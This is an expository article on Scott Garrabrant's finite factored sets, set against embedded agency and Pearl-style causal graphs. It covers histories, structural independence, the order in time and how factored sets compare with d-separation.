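# Formal frameworks for time and independence in embedded agents

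## Why does an agent inside its world need a new account of time?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about and acts in. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot whose computer sits in the same room as the things it moves. Most mathematical theories of rational action instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment, receives observations through one fixed channel and sends actions back through another. This difference affects basic notions such as what counts as a variable, when two variables are independent, and what it means for one thing to come before another.

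Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced finite factored sets in 2021 to define all of these from a single mathematical structure. He came to the subject from AI safety. In *Finite Factored Sets*, the MIRI talk that presented the idea, he described his strategy as developing a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimizing. The mathematics itself is about sets and probability.

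### Agents outside and inside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

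The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent. At each time step, AIXI takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment and chooses actions with high expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is more powerful than anything it models.

Emmy plays real life, so her choice of action is a fact about a world that contains her, and she has no function from actions to outcomes into which she could plug the alternatives. She is smaller than the world and can't store even one correct hypothesis about it in full detail, as ordinary Bayesian reasoning assumes she can. She can also modify herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four subproblems: decision theory (how to choose without a function from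 actions to outcomes), embedded world-models (how to model a world larger than the model), robust delegation (how to create a more intelligent successor that keeps to the original goals) and subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of an agent from working against the whole). They warn that the four overlap. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are its own.

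The five-and-ten problem shows how badly self-knowledge can interfere with choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so calculating the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 means dividing by zero.

An agent that reasons by proofs can do worse. Suppose it knows its own source code and looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" would make the agent take the $5. The sentence would then be true, its second half trivially so because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if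 P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The sentence is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5 without using any false information.

Theorists are still trying to bring AIXI inside its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first one considers, so guarantees that assume otherwise no longer apply. The most direct repair is to use one universal distribution for both actions and percepts. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails, and the paper's own results are partly positive and partly negative. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead starts with a computationally universal environment that simulates the agent through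 its own state transitions. All of this work still assumes a sequence of steps as part of the model. Garrabrant questions that sequence in an argument about time that uses some terms from statistics.

### Variables, independence and causal graphs

A variable is a question about which possible world is the actual one. Mathematically, it is a partition, a division of the worlds into non-empty parts that don't overlap, with one part for each answer. With four worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, "small or large?" gives the parts {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and "even or odd?" gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Four worlds allow fifteen partitions, including the one that puts all four worlds in a single part. This usage of "variable" is standard. Judea Pearl, whose work on causality is the starting point for factored sets, treats "variable" and "partition" as synonyms in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal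 Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*.

One variable is finer than another if its value always fixes the other's value, and the other is then coarser. "Which number is it?" is finer than "small or large?". "Even or odd?" is neither finer nor coarser than "small or large?", because no answer to either question settles the other. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a physical example. The kinetic energies of all the particles in a container of gas fix its temperature, so the temperature is coarser than the full list of energies.

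Two propositions A and B are independent if learning B does not change the probability of A, so P(A | B) = P(A). With four equally likely numbers, size and parity are independent because half of all the numbers are even, and so are half of the small ones. If the number 3 is ruled out, size and parity are no longer independent, because two of the three remaining numbers are even but only one of the two small ones is. A and B are conditionally independent given C if P(A | B, C) = P(A | C), which means that someone who knows C learns nothing more about A from B.

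In a causal graph, points represent variables and arrows run from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks, if there is any on the grill. The arrow from the gas level to the flame means that changing the gas level can change the flame. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it also changes the flame, but does not change the gas level.

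The rule for reading conditional independence off such a graph is d-separation. Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, defines it by way of colliders, the variables on a path at which two arrows converge. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if every path between them, followed in either direction along the arrows, contains at least one of these:

- a variable that is not a collider and belongs to Z;
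- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

Suppose that the connection, the knob, the igniter and the presence of meat vary independently of one another. The only path from the knob to the cooked meat runs knob → gas level → flame → meat, and the flame is not a collider on it. So if a cook knows the height of the flame, the position of the knob gives no further information about the meat. The gas level and the igniter start out independent, because the path between them passes through the flame, where the arrows meet, but they become dependent once the cook knows about the flame. For example, if the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody pressed the igniter.

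*d-Separation* (2013), by Pearl, Geiger and Verma, reviews the 1988 theorem that justifies the rule. The rule finds exactly the independences that hold in every probability distribution fitting the graph. A particular distribution can have further independences through numerical coincidence.

### The argument of *Saving Time*

Garrabrant's *Saving Time* (2021) starts from the account of time in causal graphs, where arrows run from earlier variables to later ones. It gives two reasons to care about time: agents gain knowledge as time passes, and they lose options as they commit themselves. A theory that gets the order in time wrong will therefore also be wrong about what an agent could have known when it committed itself.

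The other reason comes from the definition "agency is time travel". An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses an action because of them. In that sense, the consequence causes the action, even though the action happens first in clock time.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Garrabrant for the podcast AXRP in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), illustrated the difficulty with the game of Go. If his expectation of what follows a move is a simplified version of what really follows, there is an arrow from the real outcome to the expectation. There are also arrows from the expectation to the move and from the move to the real outcome. Together, the arrows form a cycle, which a causal graph can't contain.

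Filan himself raised an objection to the arrow from outcome to expectation. Guesses can be wrong, so a player's model is not a function of reality. Garrabrant conceded the point and gave two replies. First, he said that two calculators are not strictly tied to each other as physical objects, but in a high-level description one's answer determines the other's, and people analyze systems at that level anyway. Second, he suspected that determinism was a distraction from his real disagreement with Pearl, which he found hard to put into words. He doesn't think anything about a variable is real beyond the information it carries. If X and X′ always carry the same information, he sees no sense in asking which of them Y depends on, yet anyone drawing a causal graph has to start the arrow at one or the other.

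The calculator reply works for copies of an algorithm but much less well for ordinary foresight. A Go player bases expectations on past games and the current board, so those expectations would be the same even if the opponent then did something unexpected. For most agents, then, "time travel" is a figure of speech, though the puzzle is more serious when the prediction is reliable.

In Newcomb's problem, the useful order of events for making a decision differs from their order in physical time. A predictor, Omega, offers an agent a closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. Omega has already put a lot of money in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and next to nothing otherwise. In an atom-by-atom simulation of the scene, Omega fills the boxes before the agent chooses. But some of those atoms make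 up the agent, and Garrabrant thinks the agent shouldn't decide as though it couldn't change anything. From the agent's point of view, the decision seems to come first. Garrabrant calls this second ordering logical time, which orders facts by which computations depend on which others. He says he doesn't know where logical time comes from or how anyone could learn it, and he sets that question aside. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment, so it can't show how physical time works.

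The standard version of Newcomb's problem contains no loop. Garrabrant explained in the AXRP interview that the filling of the boxes and the choice both depend on a single fact, what the agent does, and that this feels circular only because logical and physical time point in different directions. A real loop appears once the agent can partly simulate Omega, because a prediction of the agent's action then becomes an input to that action, and the agent could do the opposite of whatever it reads. Any prediction the agent reads must also be a coarser description of what it will do, since reading the prediction is part of the agent's computation and the prediction therefore can't include every step of it.

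Garrabrant accepts keeping a separate order for each point of view, physical or agent-centered, but thinks this isn't enough, because of a case in which two programs play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each program, called a "FairBot", cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, both find the proof and cooperate. Each program's cooperation seems to bring about the other's, and Garrabrant considers this circle an important part of the structure, which no choice of viewpoint removes.

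He noticed that in all these cases, a coarse version of something seems to come before the thing itself. A rough model of the consequences comes before the choice, which comes before the detailed physical consequences. A rough model of the action comes before the boxes are filled. An abstract proof of cooperation comes before the two programs actually run. He hopes that the loops come from treating the coarse and detailed versions as a single variable.

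Causal graphs make this hard to express. The detailed version determines the coarse one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse. That makes the coarse version later, but in every example it comes earlier. A modeler could replace that arrow with a path from coarse to detailed. But a modeler can always add a second copy of the coarse variable, computed from the detailed one and placed after it. The two copies carry identical information, so the modeler is free to swap the early copy with the late one.

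### What a formalism has to supply

The argument implies three requirements for a formal theory, the first of which is that it should not need its variables in advance. Pearl's methods can often infer causal order from probabilities, but only after someone has supplied a list of variables, and Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out how much the inference depends on that list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom is using the wrong variables, and may base all later reasoning on the mistake. Nobody gives Emmy a list of variables. Image recognition poses the same problem on a small scale, because the data are pixels but the causes of interest are the positions of objects.

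The theory must also allow variables that are functions of one another. If every partition of a bare set of worlds counts as a variable, many variables are related this way, and Garrabrant notes that the graph methods he builds on lack the tools to infer an order among them, at least without data from interventions. An embedded agent can't avoid such variables, because it needs both a detailed and a coarse description of itself. A graph with a node for each description doesn't determine which one should have the arrow to the action.

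Finally, the order of the variables has to come from what each one depends on, not from a clock. A clock puts the filling of Newcomb's boxes before the choice, whatever the purpose of the model. It also can't order the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles, since both belong to the same instant. The order has to place a coarse description no later than a finer description of the same thing.

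## How does a factored set define variables, independence and time?

A factored set is a set of possible worlds together with some basic variables, which Garrabrant calls factors. Each combination of the factors' values gives exactly one world. Every other variable depends on some of the factors, and Garrabrant defines both independence and order in time by comparing which factors two variables depend on.

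### Writing a set of worlds as a product

A factorization of a set S is a set B of nontrivial partitions of S such that any parts chosen, one from each partition in B, have exactly one world in common. (A trivial partition puts all worlds in the same part, so it is a question with only one possible answer.) If S is finite, the pair (S, B) is a finite factored set.

The questions "small or large?" and "even or odd?" form a factorization of the set of numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, because each pair of answers fits exactly one number. Only 1 is both small and odd, for example. The sixteen pieces of the board game Quarto can be factored in the same way, by whether each is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, because every combination occurs exactly once.

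In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant presented factorization as the multiplicative version of partition. The sizes of a partition's parts add up to the size of the whole set. In a factorization, the numbers of possible answers multiply to give the number of worlds, as 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 gives the sixteen Quarto pieces. John Wentworth, a researcher in the audience, suggested the simpler picture of a factored set as a set with a coordinate system, where worlds correspond one-to-one with lists of coordinates.

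All the parts of a factor have the same size, because the number of ways to answer the remaining questions doesn't depend on which part is picked. So "is it 0?" can't be a factor of the four numbers, since its parts are {0} and {1, 2, 3}, but it is still a variable. Parts of the same size can have different probabilities, so a factor can be a heavily biased coin.

The four numbers have four factorizations:

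- the single factor "which number is it?", with parts {0}, {1}, {2} and {3};
- "small or large?" with "even or odd?";
- "small or large?" with "outer or inner?", where the outer numbers are 0 and 3;
- "even or odd?" with "outer or inner?".

There are no others, because the only ways to write 4 as a product of whole numbers larger than 1 are 4 itself and 2 × 2, and four numbers can be split into two pairs in only three ways.

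A set of six worlds has 61 factorizations, a set of eight has 1,681 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. A set with a prime number of worlds has only one, which consists of a single factor. The number of factorizations of n worlds into factors with k₁, k₂, … answers is n! / (k₁! × k₂! × …), divided by the number of ways to reorder factors of equal size. Six worlds have 720 / (2 × 6) = 60 factorizations into a factor with two answers and a factor with three, and the single-factor one brings the total to 61.

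Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had more than 300,000 entries at the time, did not include this sequence. The encyclopedia did include the simpler sequence that counts the ways to write n as a product, without distinguishing between individual worlds. He took the gap as a sign that mathematicians had hardly studied factorizations. This is weak evidence of novelty, since products of sets are a very old idea and the gap shows only that nobody had submitted this count.

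A set of worlds does not by itself favor one factorization over another, so choosing the factors means choosing what counts as primitive. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant described the factors as a preferred basis, which is why he uses the letter B. For example, there are many ways to identify one of the 32 strings of five bits, but asking for each bit in turn seems natural, and "do the first two bits match?" then seems like a question built from those answers.

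### Two bits, and what each depends on

In binary, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the left bit, Y the right bit, and V whether the two bits match. Then X is the same variable as "small or large?", Y is "even or odd?", and V is "outer or inner?". Any two of these variables determine the third and form a factorization.

Suppose one coin sets X and a second coin, V, decides whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. The natural factors are X and V, while Y is a variable but not a factor. Garrabrant told AXRP that this is the usual pattern when a later variable partly depends on an earlier one. He thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness, so the extra randomness that goes into the later variable is a factor, rather than the variable itself.

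Garrabrant uses the chimera function, which builds one world out of two, to define what a variable depends on. Given a set of factors C and two worlds s and t, χ(C, s, t) is the world that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on all the others. The definition of a factorization guarantees that exactly one such world exists.

If the factors are X and V, and s = 00 and t = 10, the chimera that takes X from s and V from t has a left bit of 0 and bits that don't match, so it is 01. Its right bit is 1, although s and t both have a right bit of 0. If the factors were X and Y instead, taking X from s and Y from t would give 00.

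A set of factors C generates a variable if the variable always has the same value at χ(C, s, t) as at s. This means that changing the factors outside C never changes the variable's value. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that generates it.

With X and V as factors, each generates itself, so H(X) = {X} and H(V) = {V}. {X} doesn't generate Y, because the chimera 01 has the same X as 00 but a different right bit. {V} doesn't generate Y either, because keeping the match from 00 and taking X from 10 gives 11, whose right bit also differs from that of 00. Generating Y takes both factors, so H(Y) = {X, V}.

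### Why there is always a smallest set

During the MIRI talk, Jason Gross asked why there couldn't be two different smallest sets of the same size, neither inside the other. That can easily happen with an ordinary list of variables. If X, Y and V are all on the list, X can be read off {X} or worked out from {Y, V}, and those two sets have nothing in common. But X, Y and V together aren't a factorization, because their values don't combine freely. (No world has X = 0, Y = 0 and bits that differ.)

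For a real factorization, the chimera function gives a short proof. Suppose that C and D both generate some variable. Start from a world s and replace its values on all factors outside D with those of t. The variable keeps its value, because D generates it. Now take the new world and replace its values on all factors outside C with those of t. The variable keeps its value again, because C generates it. The only factors that are certain to keep their values from s are the ones in both C and D. In symbols,

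χ(C ∩ D, s, t) = χ(C, χ(D, s, t), t).

So the overlap C ∩ D also generates the variable. The full set B generates every variable, and a finite B has only finitely many subsets, so the overlap of all the generating sets also generates the variable. This overlap is the history. It is the "smallest" generating set in the sense that every other generating set contains it, which is a stronger condition than having the fewest factors.

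Several useful facts follow from the definition. A factor's history contains only that factor. The history of a constant is empty, and no other variable has an empty history. The history of two variables taken together is the union of their histories. And if X is coarser than Y, then H(X) ⊆ H(Y), because any factors that fix Y also fix X. (Once an event has become known, the definition needs a further condition, because the event can tie factors together.)

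With X and V as the factors, most variables depend on both. Of the fifteen partitions of the four worlds, the constant partition has an empty history, X has the history {X}, V has the history {V}, and the other twelve have the history {X, V}.

### Independence without probabilities

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. In the two-bit example, X and V are structurally independent, but X and Y aren't, because both of their histories include X.

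All four combinations of X and Y are still possible, so knowing one bit never rules out a value of the other. Garrabrant explained on AXRP that independence also requires that changing one variable leave the other alone. If someone flips X and leaves V as it is, Y flips too, so X and Y are not independent.

The definition has consequences for probabilities, although it doesn't use them. A probability distribution fits a factored set if it makes all the factors independent of one another. If the second coin is fair, the bits match half the time, and X and Y are statistically independent. But if the bits match 51% of the time, the probability that Y = 0 is 51% when X = 0 and 49% when X = 1, so the independence of X and Y depended on the coin being fair. X and V, by contrast, are independent whatever the biases of the two coins.

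Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with two fair coins and their XOR, a variable that records whether the coins differ. They bias the first coin to 51% and mistakenly conclude that it is no longer independent of the XOR. It remains independent as long as the second coin is fair, so they needed to bias the second coin instead. This slip doesn't affect their general result that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that fits the factored set.

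Every variable has a most detailed variable that is independent of it, formed by combining all the factors outside its history. For X this is V, and for Y it is only a constant, since Y depends on every factor.

### Before and after

X is before Y if H(X) ⊆ H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(X) is a proper subset of H(Y). In the two-bit example, {X} and {V} are both proper subsets of {X, V}, so X and V are both strictly before Y. Neither X nor V is before the other.

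These relations depend on which factors are chosen. If X and Y are the factors, each has only itself in its history, and neither comes before the other. V now depends on both and comes after them. The three pairs and the single factor each give a different set of relations.

| Factors | H(X) | H(Y) | H(V) | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V strictly before Y |
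| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y strictly before V |
| Y and V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V strictly before X |
| N ("which number is it?") | {N} | {N} | {N} | each before the others, none strictly |

The worlds and variables are the same in every row, so a modeler who can choose the factors can also choose the order, unless something else restricts the choice. Garrabrant's inference method restricts it using independence in data, and accepts an order only if it holds in every factored set that fits the data.

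Only constants come strictly before a factor, because a factor's history contains only that factor, and the only smaller history is the empty one. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant compared factors with prime numbers, because only 1 comes before a prime when whole numbers are ordered by divisibility.

His main example of the order comes from Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. In the MIRI talk, he starts with a finite board and follows only the cells whose states the starting board determines. Because the rules are deterministic, each starting board gives one run of the game. The worlds are these runs, and each starting cell has a factor that divides them by whether that cell was alive at the beginning.

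A 5 × 5 board has 25 factors and 2²⁵ possible runs, about 33.6 million. After one step, the state of the center cell depends on the 3 × 3 block around it, so its history has nine factors. After two steps, its history contains all 25. The center's state after one step is therefore strictly before its state after two. If two cells in the same row of a larger board are at least three places apart, their 3 × 3 blocks don't overlap, so their states after one step are independent.

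David Spivak asked during the talk how Garrabrant knew that the histories were this large. A starting cell belongs in a history only if it sometimes makes a difference, and Garrabrant said he had built small patterns in the game to check that every cell in the histories could.

He compares a variable's history to an event's past light cone, the region of spacetime from which a signal could have reached the event. If one event could have influenced another, the earlier event's past light cone lies inside the later one's, just as an earlier variable's history lies inside a later variable's.

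### Does this order deserve the name "time"?

Garrabrant justifies the name with the theorem that X is before Y exactly when every variable independent of Y is also independent of X.

If H(X) ⊆ H(Y), a variable that shares no factor with Y can't share one with X, so every variable independent of Y is also independent of X. Conversely, suppose X is not before Y. Then some factor b belongs to H(X) but not to H(Y). The history of b is just {b}, so b is independent of Y but not of X. In the two-bit example with factors X and V, V is independent of X but not of Y, which shows that Y isn't before X.

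The theorem makes it possible to define time from independence alone, without mentioning factors. Garrabrant regards this as a natural interpretation of time that would make sense outside his framework. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that it justifies the name philosophically, but leave the argument out of their paper. One possible argument is that a fact independent of an outcome should also be independent of everything that went into the outcome, since otherwise it would be connected to the outcome through those ingredients. The definition also has a practical advantage because, as Garrabrant pointed out on AXRP, independence shows up in data much more than time does.

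By this argument, the order behaves like time in one respect, but it need not agree with a clock, and with deterministic processes it often doesn't. Any function of X is before X or has the same history as X. Suppose a machine stores both X and V at noon and has erased V by one o'clock. Its state has history {X, V} at noon and {X} at one o'clock, so the one o'clock state is strictly before the noon state.

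Another problem is that a factored set cannot order the states of a reversible process in time. If a machine flips a stored bit every second, its state at any second determines its state at every other second. Garrabrant treats variables that carry the same information as a single variable, so the machine's states at different times are all one variable.

Similarly, in the Game of Life on the 5 × 5 board, the state of the whole starting board has all 25 factors in its history, while the center cell's state after one step has only nine of them. By definition, the center's state after one step is therefore strictly before the state of the whole starting board. The comparison with light cones fails here because a past light cone includes the event at its tip, while a history includes only the part of the cone that touches the starting board.

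A reader of the published talk illustrated the objection with three cases. In the first, Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three. In the second, Alice looks first and tells Bob, who then opens seven more. In the third, Bob opens all ten and tells Alice about three of them. In every case, what Alice knows counts as strictly before what Bob knows, even when she learned it from him. The reader concluded that the relation was less about causes than about depending on fewer basic facts. Another reader agreed that "causal" wasn't quite the right word, and Garrabrant wrote in the same discussion that this pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

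The three stories look the same only because everyone in them reads and hears perfectly, so what Alice knows is the same variable as what the three envelopes contain, however she found out. The stories differ if each act of reading or listening can go wrong at random and each possible error has its own factor. If Alice and Bob look separately, each has errors that the other lacks, so neither's knowledge is before the other's. If Alice tells Bob, her errors become part of his history, and her knowledge is strictly before his. If Bob tells Alice, what he believes about the three envelopes is strictly before what she believes, because she may also have misheard him. Random errors therefore restore the expected order, as long as the beliefs being compared are about the same three envelopes.

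The same thing happens with causal graphs. Garrabrant and colleagues translate a graph into a factored set by giving each variable its own factors. They prove that one variable is then strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows runs from the first to the second. This is the best evidence for calling the order "time", because it shows that the order matches the one a causal graph gives when every variable has its own source of randomness.

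They also offer a more intuitive reading. If the factors become known one at a time, in any order, an earlier variable is never settled after a later one. This is true only if "settled" means that every factor in the variable's history is known. Take the question "are both bits 1?", with X and V as the factors. Its history is {X, V}, so X is strictly before it. But if V becomes known first and the bits don't match, the answer is already no, while X is still unknown. Garrabrant told AXRP, in a discussion of infinite strings of bits, that stopping early like this doesn't count in his framework, which requires naming in advance all the bits one will use. The order therefore describes what a variable could depend on in some world, which can differ from the order in which someone learns the answers in a particular world.

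Some of the disagreement with the clock is deliberate, because Garrabrant wanted a coarse description to come no later than a finer one, and in every factored set it does. Often the two come at the same time. If the energy of each particle in a gas is a factor, the temperature depends on all the energies, so it has the same history as the complete list of them. But the size of a number from 0 to 3 comes strictly before the number itself when the factors are size and parity, because the number also depends on parity. Likewise, an agent's rough prediction comes strictly before the detailed outcome only if some factor affects the outcome but not the prediction.

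## What can factored sets express that causal graphs cannot?

If a causal graph has nodes for both the energies of a gas's particles and the gas's temperature, d-separation misses some of the independences among them. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list of quantities X, their mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent random noise. For the gas, X is the list of energies, Y is the temperature (up to a constant), and Z is the reading of an imprecise thermometer.

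The individual energies (X) and the thermometer reading (Z) are independent given the temperature (Y), because once the temperature is known, the energies give no further information about the reading. Y and Z are independent given X, because the energies already determine the temperature. But Z is not independent of X and Y taken together, because the reading depends on the temperature.

### Why no graph fits

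A graph is a perfect map of a distribution if its d-separations match the distribution's independences exactly. A perfect map satisfies both the Markov condition, which requires every d-separation to be an independence in the distribution, and faithfulness, which requires every independence to appear as a d-separation.

The obvious graph for the thermometer is the chain X → Y → Z. It satisfies the Markov condition and implies that X and Z are independent given Y. It doesn't imply that Y and Z are independent given X, because an arrow connects Y directly to Z. The fork Y ← X → Z does imply this, but it doesn't imply that X and Z are independent given Y, because an arrow connects X directly to Z.

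Adding hidden variables doesn't help, because d-separation always obeys a rule called the intersection axiom. In its simplest form, the axiom states that if Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. (The general form allows some further variables to be known throughout.)

Graphs obey it for the following reason. Suppose a path from Z to X or Y is open when nothing is known, which means it has no colliders. If the path reaches X first, the part from Z to X has no colliders and doesn't pass through Y. Learning Y therefore can't block that part, so Z is not d-separated from X given Y. If the path reaches Y first, then by the same argument Z is not d-separated from Y given X.

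The thermometer breaks the axiom, so no graph is a perfect map of it. Statistical independence is guaranteed to satisfy the axiom only when every combination of values has positive probability. If one variable is a function of another, some combinations never occur, such as a mean of 1 for a list of zeros. In the talk published by MIRI, Garrabrant said that nobody should have wanted this axiom, because it doesn't work well with determinism.

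### The same example in a factored set

Representing the thermometer in a factored set requires a definition of history for cases where something is already known. Let C be the event that has become known. A set of factors generates X given C if it meets two conditions:

- among the worlds in C, the values of these factors fix the value of X;
- C doesn't tie these factors to the others, so any values they take in C can be combined with any values that the other factors take in C, and the result is still in C.

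H(X | C) is the smallest set that meets both conditions. Suppose two coins are the factors and C is the event that they match. The set containing only the first coin determines that coin's value but fails the second condition, because given C, heads on the first coin rules out tails on the second. So the first coin's history given C contains both coins. X and Z are structurally independent given Y if, for every value of Y, their histories given that value share no factors.

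A small version of the thermometer has three factors: coins A and B, each with value 0 or 1, and a noise coin N that adds 0 or 1 to the reading. X is the pair (A, B), Y is the mean of A and B, and Z is Y + N.

| Known facts | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B, N} |
| the mean is ½ | {A, B} | empty | {N} |
| the mean is 0, or the mean is 1 | empty | empty | {N} |
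| the values of both coins | empty | empty | {N} |

The histories of X and Z are disjoint once the mean is known, whatever its value. Once both coins are known, Y has an empty history, which can't overlap with any other. When nothing is known, Z's history shares A and B with the histories of the other two variables. The factored set therefore shows both independences and the dependence, and no false independence among X, Y and Z.

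Two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that fits the factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this equivalence also holds when a third variable is known. Their result includes the earlier theorem about d-separation as a special case, and it also covers variables that are functions of one another.

Factored sets also can't represent some patterns of independence. For example, when a message is XORed with a key of fair random bits to produce a coded text, the message is independent of the key and independent of the coded text, but the key and the coded text together reveal it. Structural independence can't reproduce this pattern, because a variable that shares no factors with either of two others shares none with the pair. The same restriction, called the composition axiom, holds for d-separation, so neither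 a factored set nor a causal graph can be a perfect map of this distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this acceptable because structural independence concerns shared sources of randomness, and the message and the coded text do share one. They appear independent only because the key's bits are exactly fair.

### Does D-separation already solve the problem?

In 1990, Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are functions of their parents, and they called the extended rule D-separation. Garrabrant and colleagues say that D-separation doesn't cover the thermometer either, but they give no proof, and the claim appears to be wrong.

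As *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) explains, D-separation adds every variable that the known variables determine to the known set, then applies the ordinary rule. In the chain X → Y → Z, X determines Y, so knowing X adds Y to the known set. The path from Y to Z is then blocked because it begins at a known variable that isn't a collider. Knowing Y blocks the path from X to Z, as before, so D-separation finds both independences. The claim might survive under a definition that forbids questions about variables already in the known set, but the independence would still be easy to read from the graph.

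*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) supports this reading. It represents a system of equations by a graph with one kind of node for variables and another for equations. Under its rule, B-separation, which draws on D-separation, a variable counts as known once everything that feeds into its equations is known. The rule gives the right answer in all three thermometer cases.

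Both rules can still miss independences, because they follow determinism only in the direction of the arrows. For example, the small thermometer could include a variable W, a copy of coin B with its own noise. The mean and coin A together determine B, so B and W are independent given the mean and A. But B has no causes in Mooij's graph, and a variable without causes counts as known only if it is conditioned on directly, so B-separation leaves the path from B to W open. In the factored set, B has only one possible value given the mean and A, so its history is empty, which implies the independence.

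Factored sets have this advantage because they record the value that an equation gives in every world, while a graph records only which variables enter the equation. If Y were "does at least one coin show 1?", the graph would have the same arrows, but someone who knew Y and saw that A was 1 couldn't work out B.

A larger difference is that factored sets also cover variables that nobody has explicitly added to the model. D-separation applies only to nodes, so a question about the variable "do the coins match?" requires adding a node for it. The small thermometer has eight worlds and therefore 4,140 partitions, each of which already has a history. This matters most when a modeler doesn't know in advance which variables will be useful.

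### Translating a graph into a factored set

Any causal graph whose variables have finitely many values can be turned into a factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues create one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. The factor specifies what value the node takes if its parents have those values. A node without parents gets a single factor. In a given world, the nodes without parents take their observed values directly from their factors. Each other node then takes its value, in the order of the arrows, from the factor that matches its parents' actual values.

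For an arrow X → Y between two binary variables, there are three factors: X itself, Y₀ (the value of Y if X is 0) and Y₁ (the value of Y if X is 1). They produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Only four combinations of X and Y can be observed, so each comes from two worlds that differ in the factor that wasn't used. X depends only on itself, and Y depends on X and on whichever of Y₀ and Y₁ applies, so

H(X) = {X} and H(Y) = {X, Y₀, Y₁}.

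X is strictly before Y, as the arrow suggests.

Suppose X is whether a patient receives a drug and Y is whether the patient recovers. Half of the patients receive the drug, and 70% of them recover, compared with 20% of the others. These three percentages are the biases of the three factors. The world in which a patient receives the drug and recovers, but wouldn't have recovered without it, has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The world in which a treated patient would have recovered either way has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07. These probabilities sum to 0.35, the observed share of patients who are treated and recover.

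Data on treatment and recovery can't show whether Y₀ and Y₁ correctly describe individual patients. The construction makes Y₀ and Y₁ independent, which implies that 6% of patients would recover only without the drug. But the same recovery percentages would result if 20% of patients always recovered, 50% recovered only with the drug and 30% never recovered, in which case the drug would harm nobody.

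Under this translation, a distribution fits the graph exactly when the factored set, together with the function from its worlds to the observed values, is a model of that distribution. Sets of nodes are d-separated exactly when the corresponding variables are structurally independent, and a node's ancestors are still the variables that come strictly before it. So whenever a graph is a perfect map, the factored set built from it is one too.

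The drawback of factored sets is their size. If all seven variables of the gas grill are binary, the four without parents need one factor each and the other three need four each, which makes 16 factors and 65,536 worlds. But a modeler who knows that the gas level, the flame and the cooking are determined by their parents can drop twelve of the factors, which leaves four factors and 16 worlds.

Translation in the other direction can fail, as the thermometer shows. Garrabrant and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a single factor takes the values 0, 1 or 2 and a second variable records whether that value is above 0. Given the factor's value, the second variable is constant and therefore independent of itself. No graph can represent this, because a node is never d-separated from itself by another node. This example is less convincing than the thermometer, because the usual definition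 of d-separation, stated in Geiger, Verma and Pearl's *d-Separation*, applies only to sets of nodes that don't overlap, so it doesn't cover whether a node is separated from itself.

### What graphs can do

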